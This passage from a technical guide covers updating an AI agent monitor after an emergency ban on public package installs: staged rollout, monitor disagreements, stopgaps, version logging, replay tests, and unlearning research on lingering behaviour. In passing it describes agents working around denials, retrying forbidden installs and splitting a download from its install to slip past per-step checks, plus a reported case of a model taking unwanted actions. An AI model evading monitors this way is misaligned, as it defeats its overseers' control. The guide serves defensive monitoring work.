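Some agent sessions stay open for weeks, though, and the ban has to take effect before they finish. The company could set a deadline after which every session switches to the new version. By then, an agent might be halfway through writing a program that depends on a library it can no longer install. The denial message should include a notice that the rule has changed and directions to the internal mirror, so that the agent doesn't treat the denial as an error to work around. If the company had loosened a rule instead, it could let old sessions finish under the old version, though some actions would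 be blocked unnecessarily.

### Settling disagreements

The company may also want two monitors to judge the same action before it runs. For example, it could keep using the monitor with the edited prompt for a few days after the retrained one arrives. It would then need a way to resolve their disagreements.

The table shows how often the final verdict would be right when a new rule forbids more than the old one and when it permits more. It assumes the earlier fidelities of 75% for the edited prompt and 90% for the retrained monitor, with independent errors.

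| What decides a disagreement | Tightened rule | Loosened rule |
|---|---|---|
| The newer monitor | 90% | 90% |
| The stricter verdict | 97.5% | 67.5% |
| A person who is always right | 97.5% | 97.5% |

When a rule is tightened, taking the stricter of the two monitors' verdicts misses a violation only if both monitors miss it. The gain would be smaller in practice, because both may miss the same installs, such as those that run through scripts. When a rule is loosened, taking the stricter verdict works worse than using either monitor alone, because both have to permit the action.

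Taking the stricter verdict also keeps every false block from either monitor. In the earlier test, the edited prompt broke eight unchanged cases and the retrained monitor broke ten. If these were all false blocks on different cases, taking the stricter verdict would produce 18 false blocks.

Having a person settle disagreements between the monitors does well in the table, but it takes time. The monitors would disagree on 30% of changed cases, or 15 an hour, and on some unchanged ones. Each agent would have to wait for the reviewer's answer, and a reviewer hurrying during an incident would also make mistakes.

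If one monitor still applies the old policy, taking the stricter of the two verdicts cancels a loosened rule, because the old monitor keeps flagging what the new rule permits. Using the newer monitor's verdict avoids this, but any regressions in that monitor then affect the final decision.

The company could handle disagreements between the monitors differently for different actions. It could take the stricter verdict on ordinary public installs and ask a person about disputed security patches, which should be few. For actions unrelated to packages, it could keep the old monitor's verdict until somebody has read the disagreements from the silent run. If the company later loosens a rule, the newer monitor should decide the cases that rule covers.

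### Releasing everywhere at once

The argument for immediate release is that every hour of delay lets through up to 50 forbidden installs, any of which could contain malware. The best evidence against immediate release comes from ordinary software, where fast configuration changes have caused some very large outages.

Google Cloud failed in this way on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. Google had released new usage-policy checks region by region, but the faulty code never ran because no existing policy triggered it. Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere.

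Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check within 40. The largest regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, partly because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Google had been careful with the code but not with the policy data. A company could make the same mistake by testing its monitor for weeks under the old policy and then sending the new policy text to every copy at once.

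Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two such outages that year. Cloudflare (2025) reports that in November a database change filled a bot-detection file with duplicate entries, making it too large for the software to load. Cloudflare sent out a new version of the file every five minutes to keep up with attackers, so the fault spread across the network. Good and bad files alternated at first, which made engineers suspect an attack. They restored an earlier file, and traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the first errors.

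Cloudflare (2025) explains that the December outage began with an urgent security fix. Engineers were releasing the fix in stages when they found that an internal testing tool didn't support it, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that reached every server within seconds. That system used an emergency switch that nobody had ever applied to this type of rule, and using it there set off a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

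Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the ability to change the whole network within seconds as "a feature", but adds that such speed is "rarely necessary". Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but did not do so for configuration changes. By May 2026, it had introduced gradual releases with automatic rollback for most of its internal configuration changes. According to Cloudflare (2026), a change made as part of this safety work caused an outage in February 2026.

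These reports don't show how often fast changes fail, because companies rarely publish accounts of the ones that work. They are also an imperfect guide to monitors, because a badly worded ban would produce normal-looking but wrong verdicts rather than a crash. The closest parallel is Cloudflare's older servers in November, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real people.

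Most of these failures were obvious quickly. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, and Cloudflare's automated checks detected both of its outages within about three. So even the ten-minute stages in the earlier table would have a good chance of catching a similar failure, while leaving only about 12 changed cases under the old rule. Wrong verdicts that look normal would take longer to find, so people should keep comparing the two versions after the release.

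The company also has to decide what a monitor should do if it can't load its new policy. Cloudflare now falls back on the last working configuration where it can, which it calls "fail stale". The same approach is sensible for most of the company's own rules, but the last working policy permits public installs, so the monitor should "fail close" on those and block them until it can load the ban.

### Stopgaps

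A stopgap can remove much of the pressure to choose between speed and caution. If the company blocks network access to public registries before the rollout starts, it can take six hours or longer to complete the rollout. If agents try to install five approved patches an hour, the block would delay 30 of them over six hours. Without the block, the old monitor would have allowed 150 forbidden installs in that time.

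Narrower permissions can work the same way. The company could remove agents' right to install anything, or require a person to approve each install. These limits can also cover actions that never reach the monitor. They need testing too, since Cloudflare's emergency switch itself caused an outage. Somebody should be responsible for lifting them, or agents will still lack access to patches after the monitor is ready.

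Pausing the agents altogether is the safest stopgap but also the most disruptive. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to the long-running model mentioned above, which only a limited group inside the company was using, after it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI used those incidents to build new tests and also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

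OpenAI then added a monitor that examines the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. For example, an agent could download a package with one command and install it from the local copy with another. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been adjusting them to interrupt less often.

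This is OpenAI's own account, and it omits the length of the pause and the number of actions caught. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations, so some of the improvement could be chance. The company can reduce that problem by testing its monitor on the exact install commands in its logs. Before lifting the network block, it should also rerun some full sessions in an isolated environment to see what the agents try after a denial.

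## Checking that the old behaviour is gone

After the company has completed the rollout and lifted the network block, its monitor may still permit an install that the ban forbids. The cause could be an old copy of the monitor, a new copy that doesn't apply the ban, or a new copy that applies it only in the kinds of cases its developers anticipated. Each cause needs a different test and repair.

| Why an old verdict persists | How to test for it | Likely repair |
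|---|---|---|
| An old version is still running | Search the verdict logs for old versions | Update or restart that copy |
| The new version doesn't follow the ban | Paired cases and replays of past installs | Reword the rule or retrain |
| The new version follows the ban only in familiar cases | New wording, languages, tools and session lengths | Add more varied examples, or enforce that part with ordinary software |

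### Version records

To find old copies, the company should record the policy version, the model version and the copy of the monitor with every verdict. The policy version should come from the text the monitor received, because a program might report the new version number from a settings file while still using the policy it loaded at startup. The company can avoid this error by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does, from the policy text in each prompt and logging it. For a retrained monitor, the record should identify the weights and the threshold.

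Suppose one of a hundred copies of the monitor never received the ban. It judges about 100 actions an hour, and each verdict carries the old fingerprint, so a search for that fingerprint would find the copy within minutes. Without version records, only a wrong verdict on a changed case would reveal the problem, and that copy receives a changed case about once every two hours.

The record also has to include enough detail to reconstruct the action, which *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes from merely logging it. If an entry shows that an agent installed a package but omits the registry's address, nobody can tell whether the ban applied. *Brain API* (2026) reports that an auditor could answer two of six likely questions from a log with only the proposed action and the verdict, and all six from its own fuller record. Its developers chose the questions, so the perfect score is unsurprising,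 but one question the short log left unanswered was whether anyone could reproduce the decision.

Even if the logs contain no old versions, an old copy might be running without sending its records anywhere. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a checkable claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. "The ban is live everywhere" doesn't meet that standard. The company could instead claim that "every package download between 14:00 on Monday and 14:00 on Tuesday had a verdict under version 12" and say that it will check this by comparing the monitor's log with the log of the network gateway that all downloads pass through.

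A single download with a version 11 verdict would disprove this claim. If the gateway's log for one hour is missing and the rest shows no such download, Zhao would call the claim undecidable rather than supported. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for some products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

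### Paired cases and replays

If only the new version is running, the company can test whether it follows the ban by giving it cases that differ only in the fact the rule depends on. The agent, command and session stay the same, and only the registry's address changes. Because approved patches are exempt, the company should also vary whether the patch is approved.

| | Release approved by the security team | Release not approved |
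|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Internal mirror | Permitted | Permitted |

The monitor passes a set only if it gets all four cases right. A monitor that blocks every public address fails on the approved release. If the agent describes the package as a "security patch" in all four cases, a monitor that relies on that phrase fails on the unapproved release.

Paired cases are artificial, so the company should also replay real ones. It should send the updated monitor past installs that the old rule permitted and the new rule forbids, without carrying them out. *Faramesh* (2026) describes this kind of replay for a system that authorises agents' actions. An organisation can check past actions against stricter rules without running the agent again.

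*Faramesh* assumes that the same input always gives the same decision. That may not be true of a language model, so the company should replay each install several times. It also has to restore the facts as they stood at the time of each install, because a patch that the security team approved on Wednesday wasn't yet approved on Monday. Like a silent run, a replay can't show what agents would try after a denial.

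Both tests need the correct verdict under the new rule as well as a record of which verdicts changed. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), one of the closest studies to the company's problem, illustrates the danger of recording only the changes. It measured how often old moderation verdicts survive a new policy. The researchers first asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify content without any policy. They then supplied a stricter or looser policy, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning on examples, and counted how many of the earlier verdicts changed.

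Fine-tuning often seemed to make the old behaviour more persistent. Llama had allowed 127 of 500 social media posts. With a stricter policy on hateful and offensive language in the prompt, it changed its verdict on 48.0% of those 127. After fine-tuning, it changed its verdict on only 21.3%. Barreto and colleagues count each unchanged verdict as a failure to override the old behaviour.

However, their results for each type of post imply that 99 of the 127 were neither hateful nor offensive, so the stricter policy should still have allowed them. Only the other 28 were changed cases. The fine-tuned model changed its verdict on 22 of those and on five of the harmless posts. The prompted model changed 61 verdicts, so it must have removed at least 33 harmless posts. Fine-tuning therefore probably produced the better monitor, with a fidelity of about 79% and far less over-blocking, although it kept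 the old verdict on six of the 28 changed cases.

### Unfamiliar cases

A monitor can pass these tests and still permit an install that looks different from the test cases. An agent might ask to "pull in a dependency" instead of "install a package". The user's instructions might be in Polish. The install might run through a script, a configuration file or a plain download followed by a local install. It might also be the five-hundredth action in a session where public installs had been routine.

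Four wordings, three languages, five tools and three session lengths make 180 combinations. Testing them all takes about two minutes at 13 seconds each, with twenty running at once. The company should report the results for each tool and language separately, so that a failure in one of them isn't lost in the average. It should also keep some categories out of both the training data and the test cases it uses to refine the prompt.

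The best evidence for testing new wording comes from research on machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small open models and applied several unlearning methods. They also trained reference models without those facts.

Some unlearned models closely matched the references on the phrasings used in training but still knew the facts when Yang and Yeung paraphrased the text. Methods that train the model on particular examples did worst. A test on new phrasings excluded 77 to 87% of the models these methods produced because the models retained the facts. Retraining a monitor on direct install commands could similarly leave the old verdict in place for other forms of the same install. The study didn't vary the language, tool or session length.

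The company should also test every output that affects what happens to the action, since two outputs of the same monitor can disagree after an edit, as they did in *Jev-Guard*. If the risk score stops the session and the verdict only goes into a report, a correct verdict doesn't prove that the ban works. The company should check standing permissions too, since they bypass the monitor.

### What a clean result proves

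Suppose the monitor still gives the old verdict on a share p of changed cases. The chance that it gives none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is the exact form of the 3/n rule. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same family of exact bounds to put an upper limit on how much an unlearned model might still reveal.

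| Changed cases tested, all clean | Highest plausible rate of old verdicts | Forbidden installs permitted per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.15 |

A single old verdict among the 40 would raise the bound to 11.3%. The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If the company picked its 40 cases by hand, it can't assume that the bound holds for live traffic.

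A company short of changed cases might ask a model to turn ten install commands into 300 by altering the package names. These don't count as 300 independent cases, because a monitor that recognises one version of a command will probably recognise the other 29. A standard correction is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each command and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 19, and the bound is 14% instead of 1%. If all versions of a command always get the same verdict, the 300 cases are worth ten, and the bound is 26%.

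Live traffic provides 300 changed cases in six hours, but it includes near-duplicates, such as a scheduled job that runs the same install every ten minutes. The company should group such installs and count each group once.

A clean result also means little if the old monitor would have passed the same test. In a test of *Jev-Guard*'s permission check, agents under attack committed no policy violations in the 48 tasks that the researchers could score. An agent with no monitor committed none either, so *Jev-Guard* doesn't claim that the monitor prevented any. The company should run its old monitor on the same cases and confirm that it permits them.

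Some tests are too small to detect any failure. Yang and Yeung found that with four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, their statistical test could not have excluded any of their 820 unlearned models, however much the models remembered. With 16 comparison facts, it excluded 498. They recommend reporting a result as "uncertified" when a test can't settle the question, and the company could do the same for any language or tool with only a few cases.

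### Habits that survive in the weights

Deleting a rule from a prompt removes the instruction but not the behaviour the model learned in training. DynaGuard-8B's results suggested this when Li and colleagues deleted the violated rules.

Retraining changes the weights, but usually only enough to get the new examples right. Changing the last few layers may be enough to replace "permitted" with "forbidden", while earlier layers keep most of what produced the old verdict. Unlearning researchers call this suppression rather than removal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, says true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may harm the model's other abilities.

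In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested which checks can detect suppression. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, including 48 whose cities the models would later have to forget. He then made suppressed versions by training only the upper layers to stop giving those answers. He froze the lower layers, so they still held the facts. For comparison, he trained reference models that never learned about the 48 people.

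Asking the models questions barely distinguished the suppressed models from the references. Kaleem scored each check by how often it ranked a randomly chosen person from one model above a randomly chosen person from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary questions scored 0.52 to 0.55, and paraphrased questions scored 0.51 to 0.58. Checks that used the models' internal activations, or measured how quickly the models relearned the facts, scored 0.65 to 1.00.

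Those more sensitive checks gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods. After one common method, probes found about as little trace of the facts as in the references. But when he briefly retrained the models on the facts about half of the people, they recovered the facts about the other half much faster than a model that had never learned them. A monitor that passes a probe test could therefore return to its old verdicts after later training, even if nobody intended this.

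The check that needed the least compute used only the probability that a model gave to the correct city. All the unlearned models gave it far less than the reference models, which had never learned the answer, because unlearning had pushed its probability down. Kaleem presents this as the same effect that Yang and Yeung found, but their unlearned models gave the forgotten facts too much probability. A comparison with a reference model should therefore look for differences in either direction.

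Retraining from an earlier starting point may not remove everything either. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 12 ways of making image classifiers forget a category. One was to retrain the general pretrained model without that category. The retrained classifier recognised none of the category's test images, but on one dataset it recognised over 95% of them after the researchers copied in certain internal features from the original classifier and amplified those features tenfold. This step may have supplied some of the ability the test was meant to detect. The general model had probably also learned about the category before fine-tuning.

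These studies used small models and simple facts or images, and none tested a monitor. The goal is also different. A company that deletes private data wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, but a monitor must still recognise a public registry to block it. An internal trace of the registry therefore isn't a sign of failure. The monitor only needs to stop treating the registry as a reason to permit an install.

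Using a reference model transfers better. The company could train a second monitor from the general model, using only labels that follow the ban, and compare the two on kinds of install that neither was trained on. If the main monitor permits many more of the forbidden installs, the old rule is a likely cause. This takes another training run, which for the company is about six hours. One reference may not be enough, because Yang and Yeung found that references trained separately on the same data also differed from each other.

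### Repeated runs and compressed models

A monitor that writes out its reasoning may vary randomly between runs, so one clean run doesn't rule out an occasional old verdict. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured this in unlearned language models by asking the same question many times and scoring the most revealing answer. For one popular method, the average score rose from 0.206 with one answer to 0.745 with 128. A reference model that had never seen the data to be forgotten also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622, so most of the increase came from having more chances to guess.

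If an agent retries after denials and has a 2% chance of getting a forbidden install through each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts is about 33%. The company should therefore run each changed case several times, though those runs still count as one case in the formula for the upper bound.

The tests should also use the exact version that will run in production. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which can undo small changes. For example, if the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, and retraining moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, both values are stored as 0.5 and the change is lost. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that storing weights in 4 bits weakened most of the unlearning methods it tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, while 8 bits usually gave results close to those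 at full precision. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that compression damages forgetting more than general usefulness, so a compressed monitor could seem to work normally while some of its old verdicts return.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that the damage varies with the method and the material. It also warns that a compressed model may appear to forget better only because it has become less capable overall. If the company's compressed monitor blocks more public installs, it should still allow approved patches and mirror installs.

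### Checks after release

People should keep reviewing a sample of live verdicts after the release, but a simple random sample would find few mistakes. If the monitor follows the ban in 95% of changed cases, it wrongly permits 2.5 installs an hour. A reviewer who reads 200 random actions an hour would find one of these about every 20 hours.

Reviewing the public installs that the monitor permitted is much more efficient. With five approved patches an hour, that is only seven or eight cases. A reviewer could read all of them, preferably without knowing the monitor's verdict, and check each against the list of approved releases. A small random sample of other actions and the gateway's list of downloads could help find installs that the search missed. The label-free alarms for changing traffic wouldn't help here.

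Appeals mostly reveal over-blocking, because a developer has reason to complain when an approved patch is blocked, but nobody appeals when the monitor wrongly allows an install. After the company tightens a rule, a lack of appeals is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor has stopped applying the old one. Appeals are more useful after the company loosens a rule, although people may stop appealing if they find a way around the monitor. Reviewers should have the current policy version in front of them when they decide an appeal, since they may also apply the old rule if they work from memory.

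Emergency rules are often temporary, and when one ends, the company should repeat the tests with the labels reversed. Suppose it withdraws the ban after three weeks, once the registries have removed the malicious package. It should create a new version of the policy without the ban, because restoring the pre-incident version would also undo any other rule changes made since. A retrained monitor may keep blocking public installs because it learned to do so from thousands of examples. The pre-incident monitor would permit them, but it lacks any later improvements.

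For the replay, the company can use ordinary installs that the monitor blocked during the ban and that the restored rule permits. If the monitor still blocks any of them, the emergency rule is still affecting its verdicts. The company also has to remove the ban from the agents' instructions, any notes they keep between sessions and any stopgap checks it added. Otherwise agents may never request a public package, and the monitor's logs would contain no wrong verdicts even if it still enforced the ban.
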